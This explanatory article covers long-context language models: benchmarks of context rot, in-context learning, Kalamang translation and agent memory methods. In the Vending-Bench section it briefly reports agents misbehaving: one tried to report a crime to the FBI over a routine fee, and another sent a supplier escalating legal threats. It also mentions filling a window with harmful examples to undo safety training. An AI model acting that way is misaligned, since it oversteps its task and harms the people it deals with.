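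Several models lost more than 40% of their scores in retrieval and in question answering. Huang and colleagues measured retrieval with the eight-needle version of MRCR, on which Gemini 3.1 Pro's average fell from 85.0 to 49.7, a loss of 42%. GPT-5.2 lost 46% in retrieval and 59% in question answering, and Claude Opus 4.5 lost 79% in question answering.

Some of these losses come from the size of the window. When an input was too long for a model, the researchers cut out the middle of the text. GPT-5.2's window is 400,000 tokens, so it never received the full text at the two longest lengths, and its losses are weak evidence of how well it reasons over text that fits in its window. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has a million-token window, is a better example.

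Losses in code understanding were low for nearly all models. Huang and colleagues suggest that the code tasks depend more on local structure, so a model can often answer from one part of the project. Many of the tasks are also multiple-choice questions, where guessing keeps scores from falling far. The scores were also not high to begin with. GPT-5.2 averaged 88.2 in retrieval up to 128,000 tokens but only 41.4 on code. Across the 26 models, the correlation between the two skills was 0.07, so a model's retrieval score is almost useless for predicting how well it will understand a large codebase.

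ATLAS also tests reasoning by giving the model a long list of links between points and asking it to find, for example, every point a certain number of steps from a given start. Chroma's study points out that in tests of this kind, a longer list also means a larger network to search. A lower score may therefore result from a harder problem as well as from a longer text.

Models that reason before they answer lost less overall. Eleven of the 15 lost under 25% of their combined score, while losses among the other models ranged from 19.8% to 60.5%. Huang and colleagues treat this only as a correlation, and their own data give a reason for caution. They tested three models both with and without reasoning:

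| Model | Mode | Score up to 128,000 tokens | Score up to 1 million | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | Reasoning | 71.0 | 54.4 | 23% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | No reasoning | 63.1 | 50.6 | 20% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Reasoning | 64.3 | 47.1 | 27% |
| Kimi K2.5 | No reasoning | 60.1 | 40.6 | 32% |
| GLM-5 | Reasoning | 64.3 | 44.3 | 31% |
| GLM-5 | No reasoning | 49.5 | 37.3 | 25% |

Reasoning raised every score, but two of the three models lost a larger share of their score when reasoning. The strongest models in the sample all reason, which probably explains much of the general pattern. Claude Opus 4.6, a reasoning model, had the smallest loss, at 8.5%, compared with an average of 24.3%.

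### Why accuracy falls

Researchers have proposed several causes. More training could remove some of them, but others may come from the design of the models.

One proposal is that attention gets spread over too many tokens. Anthropic's guide to context engineering, which Lee quotes, describes an "attention budget" that every new token depletes. The arithmetic is simple. Suppose one token is relevant and its score exceeds the scores of all the others, which are equal, by *g*. In an input of *n* tokens, its share of attention is

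share = *e*^*g* / (*e*^*g* + *n* − 1)

If the gap *g* is 10, the share is 96% in an input of 1,000 tokens, 42% at 30,000 and 2% at a million. To keep the share at 96% at a million tokens, *g* would have to be about 17. These values are illustrative, and a real model has many attention heads that look for different things. The gap needed to keep the same share grows by only 2.3 for every tenfold increase in length, so a model could in principle learn to make up for the extra tokens.

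Another proposal is that models get too little practice relating widely separated tokens because developers train them mostly on shorter texts. Du and colleagues favor an explanation of this kind.

Their experiments allow a rough comparison of the two proposed causes. When they put all the blanks in front, the distance between the facts and the question stayed the same, and with rotary encoding only that distance affects the attention scores between them. The loss of up to 20 points must therefore have another cause, most likely that the blanks took up attention. Masked filler takes up no attention and changes only the distance, yet it caused losses of up to 50 points, and the losses were larger than with the blanks in front in seven of the eight combinations of model and task. Both causes seem to affect these small models, and distance seems to have the larger effect.

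A third possibility is that training includes too few tasks that need the whole input. Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *A Decomposition Perspective to Long-context Reasoning for LLMs*, wrote a program that generates such tasks. It hides labels in a set of unrelated documents and attaches a small question to each label. The model might have to find the document that contains labels 3 and 5, then answer the question attached to label 4 in that document. The best open model they tested found a label and answered its question 74% of the time, but scored only 31.5% on tasks that combined locations in this way.

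Training on about 4,000 of these artificial tasks raised the average score of a model with 32 billion weights from 46.3% to 54.0% on six other long-context tests. The training inputs were at most 24,000 tokens long, while the test inputs went up to 128,000. RecaLLM's gains at 128,000 tokens came from training on texts of no more than 10,000. Both results suggest that models had not learned to make good use of input lengths they could already handle. This is encouraging for developers, because tasks this short are easy to produce, unlike good training texts of a million tokens.

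None of these causes explains Chroma's results with shuffled text, which had the same number of tokens and the same distances as the original. The content of the surrounding text evidently also matters, in ways nobody has yet explained.

### Whether attention sets the limit

Lee argued in November 2025 that attention itself is the problem. He doesn't think about what he ate for breakfast in 2019 while writing an article, but a model weighs every token in its window each time it writes a new one. He compared this to a database without an index, which works well in a small test but becomes hopelessly slow with real data. He suspected that models would run into "fundamental limitations of the attention mechanism" relatively soon, and that reasoning over much longer inputs might require a new design. He thought the techniques for keeping irrelevant text out of the window would only mitigate the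 problem.

Scores at a fixed length have risen a lot since 2025. In AA-LCR, a test from Artificial Analysis, a model answers 100 questions about sets of real documents, each about 100,000 tokens long. A typical question requires comparing financial figures from several company reports, and no document gives the answer directly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test that August, OpenAI's o3 led with 69%. On the current version, Kimi K3 leads with 88.7%, followed by Step 5 Preview with 88.3% (Artificial Analysis, *AA-LCR v1.1*). The comparison is inexact because the test has changed since 2025.

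People who checked the questions for Artificial Analysis typically got 40% to 60% right on the first attempt, so o3 was already ahead of them in 2025. The question writers had looked for questions that weaker models failed, which should have favored the checkers. But the checkers included students on short contracts, and someone who worked with these companies' accounts every day would probably have done better.

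*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* also found little sign of a barrier on an easy task, answering questions that each required two facts hidden among thousands of unrelated ones. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98% correctly at every length up to a million characters, or roughly 250,000 tokens.

Lee's prediction therefore looks too pessimistic for inputs of about 100,000 tokens. It is harder to judge at a million tokens. Most models in ATLAS did much worse at that length, but Claude Opus 4.6 lost little, which suggests that training and other improvements can still help a lot. Developers have also begun to change attention in the direction Lee wanted. The sparse attention in DeepSeek's 2026 models works somewhat like an index, although it still has to scan the whole text.

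Models still have plenty of room to improve on harder tests. In Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA*, models answer questions about long, fragmented medical records, and an answer passes only if it is complete and contradicts nothing in the record. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest pass rate, 43.9%. The highest scores by any model are 98.9% for accuracy alone and 64.8% for completeness, so the leading models rarely contradict the record but often leave something out. The length of the records may not be the only reason for these omissions, since deciding what belongs in a complete answer also takes medical judgment. But omissions would be just as serious in a codebase, where overlooking a single use of a function can break the program.

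## Learning from material placed in the window

A model can also learn things from a long input that aren't in its weights, such as an unfamiliar language or the rules of a new game. In 2024 Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro translated Kalamang, a language almost absent from the internet, using a grammar book placed in its context window. As one of its developers said, it did not translate better than a human expert. Later experiments suggest that such models learn mostly from the book's example sentences. Researchers still disagree about whether a much longer window would let a model learn a job the way people do.

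### How a model can learn with fixed weights

In-context learning means getting better at a task by using material in the window, without any change to the weights. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, compare it to an open-book exam, and training to a closed-book one. During training, a procedure called gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors on examples. The model can then do the task without seeing the examples again, whereas in-context learning requires them to stay in the window.

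One explanation of how this works is that attention itself carries out gradient descent, on a small temporary model. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that this is possible for regression, the task of finding a rule that links inputs to outputs. Suppose the rule is *y* = *wx*, and the window holds *n* examples, each with an input *x*ᵢ and an output *y*ᵢ. Gradient descent starts with *w* = 0. If the error is half the sum of the squared differences between predicted and true outputs, the first step changes *w* to

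*w* = *η*(*x*₁*y*₁ + *x*₂*y*₂ + … + *x*ₙ*y*ₙ)

where *η* sets the size of the step. The prediction for a new input *x* is then

*wx* = *η*[(*x*₁*x*)*y*₁ + (*x*₂*x*)*y*₂ + … + (*x*ₙ*x*)*y*ₙ]

Attention can calculate the same sum. If each example has key *x*ᵢ and value *y*ᵢ, and the query is *x*, then comparing the query with a key gives the score *x*ᵢ*x*. The sum of the values weighted by these scores is the prediction, apart from the constant *η*. The match is exact only without the step that turns scores into shares adding up to 1, so von Oswald and colleagues used a simplified attention that omits it.

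For example, the right *w* for the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) is 2. With a step size of 0.1, the first step gives *w* = 0.1 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 1, so the prediction for an input of 3 is 3 instead of 6. A second attention layer can take another step based on the remaining errors, which raises *w* to 1.5 and the prediction to 4.5. A third raises the prediction to 5.25. The model's own weights stay the same throughout, because *w* exists only in its intermediate results.

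Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer on random regression problems with ten examples each, and it learned nearly the same weights they had worked out by hand. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) then proved that one step of gradient descent is the best a layer of this kind can do on such problems. Douglas told Patel in their 2024 interview that he liked this line of work, in which several layers of attention look very similar to the same number of steps of gradient descent.

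It is much less certain that large language models learn this way. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, point out that the models in these experiments had trained only on regression problems, whereas a language model trains on ordinary text. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, the hand-built solution would require more than 99.99% of the weights that produce the keys and queries to be zero, and LLaMA's real weights are far less sparse. The order of the examples also makes no difference to gradient descent, which averages the errors over all of them, but LLaMA-7B's predictions varied when Shen and colleagues gave it the same eight classified news items in ten different orders.

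They conclude that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis. *From Words to Numbers* (2024), which tested how well GPT-4 and Claude 3 could fit functions to examples in the window, likewise calls it "a topic of debate". Von Oswald and colleagues had themselves expected their findings to explain only a limited part of a complex process. The mathematics proves that attention can learn, at least in a simple case, but it doesn't show how much a large model can learn from a book.

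### Kalamang from a grammar book

Fewer than 200 people speak Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea. In 2023, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues used it for a test called Machine Translation from One Book (MTOB). The model receives a 573-page grammar by the linguist Eline Visser, a bilingual word list, and about 400 Kalamang sentences with English translations. It then has to translate new sentences between Kalamang and English in both directions. Kalamang has no close relative with many speakers, so the model can't translate it well using only what it learned in training.

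For comparison, Tanzer learned to translate Kalamang from the same materials. According to the newsletter article *True Zero-shot MT*, he read the grammar for more than ten hours, then translated the test sentences over several weeks while consulting the example sentences and the internet. Every model tested in 2023 did worse, and Claude 2 came closest. None had a window long enough for the whole grammar, which is 484,000 tokens according to *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025).

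When Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024, its chief scientist for AI, Jeff Dean, highlighted the model's results on the Kalamang language. Computer Weekly's *Google claims AI advances with Gemini LLM* reported that Gemini scored 4.36 out of 6 on translation from Kalamang into English, while a human learner scored 5.52. Google's technical report, quoted in Slator's *Google AI Chief Touts Ultra Low Resource Machine Translation in Gemini*, said that Gemini learned to translate from English into Kalamang "at a similar level to a person learning from the same content".

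A month later, Douglas told Patel that the model had learned the language "better than a human expert could, over the course of a couple of months". That overstates the results. Gemini was clearly worse than Tanzer at translating into English, and Google said only that it was about as good at translating from English. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (Petty, Goe and Linzen, 2026) sums up both MTOB and the Gemini report as finding that models fell short of the human baseline. Tanzer was also a beginner with a few weeks' practice, not an expert. Douglas could fairly have said that Gemini came close to a diligent beginner without needing weeks of practice.

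The comparison had weaknesses. Tanzer graded both Gemini's translations and his own. Each direction had only 50 test sentences, most of them short and easy, and he may have picked up some of the language from the test itself. One skeptic quoted by Slator asked whether anyone had consulted any of the 200 or so people who could really judge the translations.

Google also tested the model with only half of the grammar, and the result bears directly on the value of long windows. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, noted in the blog post *The Gemini 1.5 Report* that the second half was "essentially worthless", and wondered how a human learner would have done without it.

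### Example sentences and explanations

Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, split the book into two parts, one with its translated sentences and words and the other with its explanations of the grammar. They gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model than the one in Google's announcement, and scored its translations from 0 to 100 by how closely their words and letter sequences matched reference translations.

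| Material in the window | Length in words | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Translated sentences and words only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Whole book, word list and 400 more sentences | 113,400 | 43.7 | 46.1 |
| The book's sentences, word list and 400 more sentences | 29,400 | 40.7 | 46.6 |

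Translation into English was slightly better with the book's sentences and words alone than with the whole book, though they were less than a fifth of its length. Translation into Kalamang scored 3.6 points higher with the whole book, but the gap shrank to 0.7 when the researchers added word-by-word notes to the sentences. The book's explanations did help a model that was given nothing else. But Aycock and colleagues found that scores rose with the share of the test's words that appeared anywhere in the input, so the explanations may have helped mainly because they contain Kalamang words.

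They also trained a small translation model, with 1.3 billion weights, on the book's sentences for an hour on a single GPU. It scored 34.2 into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book in its window. It scored only 28.6 into English, so the claim that training a small model works as well holds only for translation into Kalamang.

A grammar written for linguists may be an unfair test, since it describes a language without trying to teach it. In a different task, Gemini had to tell real Kalamang sentences from ones with their words rearranged. It did best when given the example sentences and a standardized list of grammatical features, such as the usual word order. The list was about 68,400 words, nearly as long as the book's explanations, so it did not help by being shorter. Gemini could evidently use some grammatical information when the researchers presented it in a more suitable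 form.

Petty and colleagues tested newer models on invented pairs of languages. They gave each model the complete grammar and vocabulary as a list of rules, with no translated sentences to imitate, and counted only exact translations as correct. GPT-5 was almost perfect with the smallest grammars and with the shortest sentences, so it could apply rules from its window. Its accuracy fell sharply as the list grew toward the several thousand rules that a human language would need. The study also found that scores based on overlapping letters and words, like those in the table above, make translations look much better than they are.

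Training can improve a model's ability to use such material. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) gave a model with 4 billion weights a few dozen dictionary entries, several translated sentences and sometimes passages from a grammar, and rewarded it for good translations. Its average score on five languages absent from its training, including Kalamang, rose from 18 to 27 on a similar scale. Training the same model to reproduce correct translations lowered that average to 9, although this method worked better for the languages it had trained on. The rewarded model had apparently learned something about using a dictionary and a grammar, whatever the language. It did not need a long window, because software selected short extracts for each sentence.

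### More examples in the prompt

Early tests of in-context learning used a handful of examples. Longer windows leave room for hundreds or thousands, an approach called many-shot learning. Ghosh and colleagues compared this approach with training across 18 open models, using up to 1,024 strings from invented formal languages. They checked whether each model gave correct new strings a higher probability than slightly wrong ones. Training usually worked better when the new strings came from the same language as the examples, and the two methods did equally well when they came from a different one. The performance of in-context learning also varied a lot between models, and even with the symbols the language used.

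The models in this comparison had at most 13 billion weights, so larger ones may do better. Ghosh and colleagues mention, from earlier work with many examples, that training can make a model forget some of its general language ability, a problem in-context learning avoids. But Bricken warned Patel that a model's ability to learn from whatever is in its window could be dangerous, because a user could fill the window with a hundred examples of harmful answers and undo some of the model's safety training.

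### CL-bench

CL-bench (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) covers much more than sentence translation. Its 1,899 tasks, based on 500 sets of material, test a wide range of things that a newcomer to a job might have to learn from documents. Experts spent about 20 hours on each set, inventing the material, altering existing texts or choosing very obscure ones. Without the material, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks.

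The researchers divided the tasks into four types. The table gives the share that three models solved.

| Type | Example | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist knowledge | Judging a case under the laws of an invented country | 25.3% | 23.7% | 15.5% |
| Rule systems | Writing code in a new programming language | 23.7% | 19.0% | 17.7% |
| Procedures | Solving a problem with a product from its manual | 23.8% | 22.6% | 16.4% |
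| Discovery and simulation | Working out a law from experimental data | 18.1% | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| All tasks | | 23.7% | 21.1% | 15.8% |

GPT-5.1 had the best score of the ten models in the study, 23.7%, and the average was 17.2%. These are low scores for inputs that average only about 10,000 tokens, but the marking is strict. Each task has an average of 16.6 yes-or-no criteria, and an answer has to meet all of them. If a model had an independent 92% chance of meeting each criterion, it would still solve only 24% of tasks with 17 criteria. GPT-5.1's score could therefore come from answers that are mostly right.

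In one task, a user wants a drone to deliver hazardous goods urgently and asks for a command that skips the safety checks. No such command exists in the drone's documentation, which requires an airspace request before the flight. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the command. But the procedure it offered left out the airspace request, the drone's number and the destination, so it met only two of the four criteria. That procedure would have been useless in a real company, which is a good argument for strict marking.

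GPT-5.1 ignored relevant material in 55% of its failed answers and misapplied it in 62%, and in some answers it did both. Models with better overall scores tended to ignore material less often, but all ten models misapplied it in 60% to 66% of their failures, so better retrieval would fix only part of the problem. Giving GPT-5.1 more time to reason raised its score by just 2.5 points.

Scores fell as inputs got longer. Dou and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5's solve rate was over 20 percentage points lower on inputs of more than 120,000 tokens than on inputs under 15,000. That figure is uncertain, because the paper elsewhere gives 65,000 tokens as the longest input. The longer inputs may also have come with harder tasks. Chroma's study of context rot lengthened the input while keeping the task the same, but Dou and colleagues did not. The discovery and simulation tasks, which were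 the hardest for most models, also had the longest inputs on average.

GPT-5.1 also graded the answers, including its own, though grades from two other models matched its grades more than 90% of the time. All ten models date from 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger ones, so the scores are a poor guide to what models can do in late 2026. The scores also don't show whether people would do better, since a newcomer who had to apply an unfamiliar manual without omitting anything would fail many of these tasks too.

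### Whether a very long window could replace continual learning

Continual learning means keeping and building on new knowledge after deployment. Epoch AI calls the lack of it one of the biggest obstacles to the practical use of AI, and argues that very long windows offer a way to address it. A model with a record of all its earlier work in the window could review its mistakes and corrections without being retrained. This would take far longer windows than today's, since a million tokens of screenshots covers only about half an hour of computer work. Dou and colleagues also see learning from context as an alternative to retraining, which is expensive and can make a model forget what it knew.

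In the 2024 interview, Patel suggested along similar lines that learning from the window might need fewer examples than training does, because a model can think about the material as it takes it in, as people do with a textbook. By 2025 he had become more skeptical, and argued that people improve on the job in ways that text in a window does not capture. An engineer who has worked on a codebase for a year knows which parts break easily and which warnings don't matter, but could put only some of that into words, so a model with the engineer's notes in its window would miss the rest.

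Epoch AI accepts that a written summary loses a lot of information about how people do a task. It replies that a much longer window would reduce the need to summarize, and that a model could use idle time to connect new information with old. Images and sound can also become tokens, so the record can include more than text. These answers are reasonable for experience that somebody records but, as Epoch AI acknowledges, companies would first have to digitize much more of their work and share it with the model.

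The model would also have to make good use of the record. Epoch AI mentions a test in which models run a small vending-machine business and sometimes lose large sums well before their windows are full. Users also find that a model can give too much weight to earlier mistakes in a long conversation, so they prefer to start a new one. In that case, the record of past errors makes the model worse instead of helping it learn.

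An experiment from October 2026, described in *Learning to Learn a Language*, gives Epoch AI's idea some support. The model had trained only on artificial sequences, never on real text. When it processed Wikipedia articles in six languages, its predictions improved steadily as the input grew. Its weights never changed, so everything it learned about these languages came from the window. Even with a million bytes of text, or about 200,000 English words, it predicted less well than ordinary models trained on trillions of tokens, so a long window was a poor substitute for training in this case. But a model used for a job has already learned the language and much about the field from training, and would need the window only to learn that particular job.

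In a method between the two, Eyuboglu and colleagues trained a key-value cache for a given set of documents while leaving the model's weights unchanged. When they trained the cache to reproduce the text, the model could do so perfectly with less than a hundredth of the usual memory, but it answered other kinds of questions badly. So they had the model generate questions and answers about sections of the text, then adjusted the cache until the model's predictions matched those it made with the section itself in the window. These caches worked as well as having the documents in the window and used 38.6 times less memory on average.

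They also tried the method on Kalamang, with a Llama model whose window holds 128,000 tokens. With a cache trained on the whole 484,000-token grammar, the model scored 11 points higher than it did with roughly the first 130,000 tokens of the book in its window, and about as well as it did with a hand-picked selection from the book. Epoch AI suggests that a trained cache could store knowledge that a text summary would lose. But the result supports training more than it supports longer windows, because the model learned from a book that its window could not hold.

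*SIEVE* (2026) puts the knowledge into the weights instead, and also uses Kalamang as a test. If such methods become efficient enough to run every night, a model could learn from each day's work without a very long window. But they still need a record to train on, so they don't help with what Patel's experienced worker knows but never writes down.

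## Long tasks that outgrow the window

An AI agent can produce far more text in a week of work than its context window holds. Developers get around this by having the agent search old material, summarize it, take notes or hand parts of the job to other copies of the model. Each method loses some information. Even so, the length of software tasks that models complete with a 50% success rate rose from about an hour in early 2025 to about a work week in late 2026, while the longest windows on flagship models did not grow.

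### How an agent fills its window

An agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly. The model chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a test. Other software carries out the action and adds the result to the window for the next call. The window therefore fills with the agent's actions and their results, including its mistakes. If the model guesses wrong about a bug, the guess, the failed repair and the error messages stay in the input, and the model processes them again before every later step.

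Suppose an agent has to move an online shop from one payment company to another, a job that would take an engineer a week. The shop's program has 300,000 lines, or about 3 million tokens. Each step adds 2,500 tokens to the window on average, mostly file contents and test results, and the job takes 2,000 steps. The history then comes to 5 million tokens, and a million-token window is full after 400 steps, roughly the first of the engineer's five days. (The numbers are invented for illustration.)

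The amount of text the model reads grows much faster than the history. If each step adds *s* tokens, the total over *n* steps is

total = *s* · *n*(*n* + 1)/2

which is about 200 million tokens for the first 400 steps and a billion if the agent fills the window five times. If the agent instead cleared its history every 40 steps, at 100,000 tokens, it would read only about 100 million tokens in the whole job. Even with a saved key-value cache, the model has to attend to the old text at every step. Since accuracy also tends to fall as the input grows, developers have good reasons to shorten the history long before the window is full.

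### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests whether models can keep a simple job going for a long time. The agent runs a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day. It looks for wholesalers, emails them orders and sets prices, while a second agent stocks the machine and collects the cash. The score is the agent's net worth at the end, including unsold goods. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

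The agent receives only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, although the models' windows ranged from 100,000 to 2 million tokens. To compensate, it can write to a notepad and two other memory stores. Most runs used about 25 million tokens, but that total counts text again each time the model processes it. If half of the messages came from the model, 1,000 calls with up to 30,000 tokens each would account for the whole total.

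The table gives averages over five runs for six of the nine models, and the result of one person who played for five hours.

| Player | Net worth | Worst run | Day sales stopped | Day memory was full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 52 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | never | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50 |
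| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 50 | 47 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 25 | 111 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet made more money on average than the person, but in its worst run it sold nothing. Most failures began when an email gave an order's arrival date and the agent told its helper to stock the machine that morning, before the goods had come. The helper then reported an error. A person would have waited or checked again. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to close the business, then noticed that the $2 fee was still leaving its account and tried to report a financial crime to the FBI. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent a supplier daily threats of legal action, with a deadline that shrank from 30 days to one second. In its worst run, o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages typing out the names of its tools instead of calling them. The models rarely recovered, though Gemini 2.0 Flash once did after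 more than 700 messages.

Backlund and Petersson argue that a full memory did not cause these breakdowns. Across the nine models, the correlation between the day the memory filled up and the day sales stopped was 0.167. But this low figure depends on a single model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling long before its memory would have been full. Among the other eight, the correlation is about 0.81, and three Gemini models stopped selling within a week after their memory filled up. Once its memory is full, an agent starts to lose its oldest messages, which could include a supplier's address or the price of an order. The higher correlation doesn't prove that forgetting was the cause, because an agent that does more each day takes fewer days both to fill its memory and to use up its 2,000 messages.

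Their other evidence is better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its memory was full. GPT-4o mini did worse with a memory of 60,000 tokens than with 30,000, and its performance also declined over time with 10,000. The misunderstanding about deliveries has little to do with memory, since the email with the date was usually recent. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have replaced them. *AutoVend* (2026) notes that a successor, Vending-Bench 2, extends the job to a simulated year and includes a version where several agents compete.

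### An agent that plays Pokémon

*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on a family of models, describes an agent that played the video game Pokémon Blue. The agent received a screenshot and some data from the game's memory, and chose which buttons to press. Once its context grew long, it tended to repeat old actions. This may be a side effect of in-context learning, in which a model picks up patterns from its input. If the input shows the agent walking into the same wall many times, the model may continue that pattern.

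The agent's software kept the history much shorter than the million-token window allowed. It replaced the record of actions with a summary every 100 turns and compressed the summaries again every 1,000 turns, according to a passage from Google's report reproduced in *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026). Every 25 turns, a second copy of Gemini read the same context and tried to point out mistakes and things the first copy had made up.

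### Ways of working past the window

The simplest way to keep more than the window holds is to put everything in a store outside it and bring back a few passages when the agent needs them. In one common method, software turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same with the agent's query, and picks the passages with the highest similarity:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

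Here *a* and *b* are the two lists. The store keeps the exact wording of every passage, but the agent works only with those the search returns. Suppose the payment agent reads a rule on Monday that refunds must be in the currency of the original purchase. On Thursday a refund test fails with a message about a wrong amount. The agent has no reason to search for currencies, and searching for the error message may not bring up the rule. Retrieval works well for things with distinctive names, such as functions and customers, but badly when nothing in the task indicates what information is missing.

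Compaction replaces earlier context with a summary. If a million tokens become 5,000, the agent can keep the aim of the job, the main decisions and a list of what remains to be done. Most details are lost, and the model has to choose which to drop before it knows which will matter. On Tuesday the payment agent tries a newer encryption library and gives it up because the old computers in the shop's warehouse can't run it. If the summary mentions only that the agent kept the old library, the agent may well try the newer one again on Friday. The risk grows with repeated compaction, since a detail with a 95% chance of surviving each summary has about a 60% chance of surviving ten. A summary can also preserve a false belief without the evidence that would have corrected it. For example, if the agent wrongly writes "the order has arrived" in its summary of the week, it no longer has the email that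 would have shown the mistake.

Agents can also write notes to a file as they work. A note survives compaction word for word, so the payment agent could record the warehouse problem on Tuesday and find it again on Friday. But the agent has to recognize that something is worth writing down, and later has to read the file. In *Vending-Bench*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary of each day's business and never retrieved one, although Backlund and Petersson think the writing itself may have helped it reason. GPT-4o mini used its note storage about equally often whether it could see 10,000 tokens or 60,000, so it apparently didn't take more notes to make up for seeing less. The human player wrote down suppliers' addresses and account numbers. Claude Fable 5's gains from saved notes in a card game suggest that newer models are better at using notes. Notes can also go out of date, so one written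 on Wednesday saying that all refund tests pass may be false by Thursday.

A main agent can give parts of the job to sub-agents, which are other copies of the model, each with a fresh window. Thirty sub-agents could each read 100,000 tokens of the shop's program and report every place that handles payments. If each report were 1,000 tokens, the main agent would read 30,000 tokens instead of 3 million. This works best when the parts are mostly independent. If a function in one part makes a change in another unsafe, no sub-agent sees both, and the main agent can miss the conflict unless the reports mention the function and the change. A sub-agent also starts with only the information the main agent gives it, so it may install the library that failed on Tuesday. Checking the reports helps to some extent. In *Vending-Bench*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet often asked its helper what it had done, while other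 models generally just assigned the task.

*Recursive Language Models* (2025) combines searching with sub-agents. Software stores the input as a variable in a programming environment instead of putting it all in the model's window. The model writes code to examine the text, for example to print the first page, search for a word or split it into chapters. The software cuts off long printouts so that they don't fill the window. The code can also call the model again on any piece and store the answer in another variable. To find every payment function, the model could write a loop that goes through all 3 million tokens, asks a fresh copy of the model about each file, and combines the answers. The stored text is complete, and the loop doesn't skip files in the middle. The weak point is the program the model writes. If it splits the text in the wrong place or asks the copies the wrong question,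 the answer can be wrong even though every line was available.

In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) reproduced the method with two open models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2. One level of calls improved accuracy on complex reasoning. The method lowered accuracy on simple retrieval, and so did adding a second level, in which the copies could call further copies. It also took much longer, in one case 344.5 seconds instead of 3.6. A plain search or a single reading of the text is evidently better for easy questions.

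An agent can use several of these methods at once. The payment agent could keep its current files in the window, compact its history every evening, record the warehouse problem in a file and send sub-agents to look for payment code. It would still have to judge what to keep and when to look for it, and a longer window would only partly replace that judgment.

### Conversations of up to 10 million tokens

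In *Beyond a Million Tokens* (2025), Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues compared some of these methods on a test called BEAM. They used language models to generate 100 conversations between a user and an assistant, from 100,000 to 10 million tokens long. Each follows a planned storyline with a fixed cast of family and friends. For the longest ones, the researchers linked ten plans, such as successive stages of a trip abroad. Each conversation has 20 questions covering ten abilities, including recalling a fact, putting events in order, noticing contradictory statements, and declining to answer when the conversation doesn't contain the answer. People checked the questions and split the ideal answers into separate points, and a model scored each response 0, 0.5 or 1 on each point. Questions about the order of events had their own measure.

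The researchers tested four models in three ways. The plain models received the whole conversation or the latest part that fit. With retrieval, they received the five most similar exchanges. The researchers' own method, LIGHT, added the latest exchanges and a file of notes, which software compressed to 15,000 tokens whenever it grew past 30,000. The table gives the average score of the four models, calculated from the published results.

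| Length of conversation | Plain models | Retrieval | LIGHT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 1 million tokens | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| 10 million tokens | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.23 |

No method did well at any length, and all got worse as the conversations grew. Plain models were bound to do worse at 10 million tokens, because a model with a million-token window received at most the last tenth of the conversation. Meta's Llama 4 Scout has a window long enough for the whole conversation, but Tavakoli and colleagues left it out because running it took too much computation.

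Much of the advantage of retrieval came from questions that had no answer. At a million tokens, Llama 4 Maverick correctly declined to answer 74% of these with retrieval and 22% with the whole conversation in its window. On the other nine abilities, it averaged 0.26 with either five retrieved exchanges or the full conversation. LIGHT raised that average to 0.33. At 10 million tokens, the average was 0.25 with LIGHT and 0.20 with retrieval alone. LIGHT's notes helped most with summaries, where five exchanges can't cover a whole conversation. At 10 million tokens, Maverick scored 0.28 on summaries with LIGHT and 0.05 with retrieval, but it was worse at looking up single facts with LIGHT, scoring 0.30 compared with 0.38 for retrieval.

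All the methods nearly always failed to notice contradictions, with no average above about 0.05. This would be a serious weakness in a long job, where a customer may contradict on Thursday what they said on Monday. But the models were small or are now outdated (the others were GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a Qwen model with 32 billion weights), and the scores at 10 million tokens seem to be based on only about 20 questions per ability. BEAM is therefore better evidence of how the methods compare than of what the best agents of late 2026 can remember.

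### Longer tasks in windows of the same length

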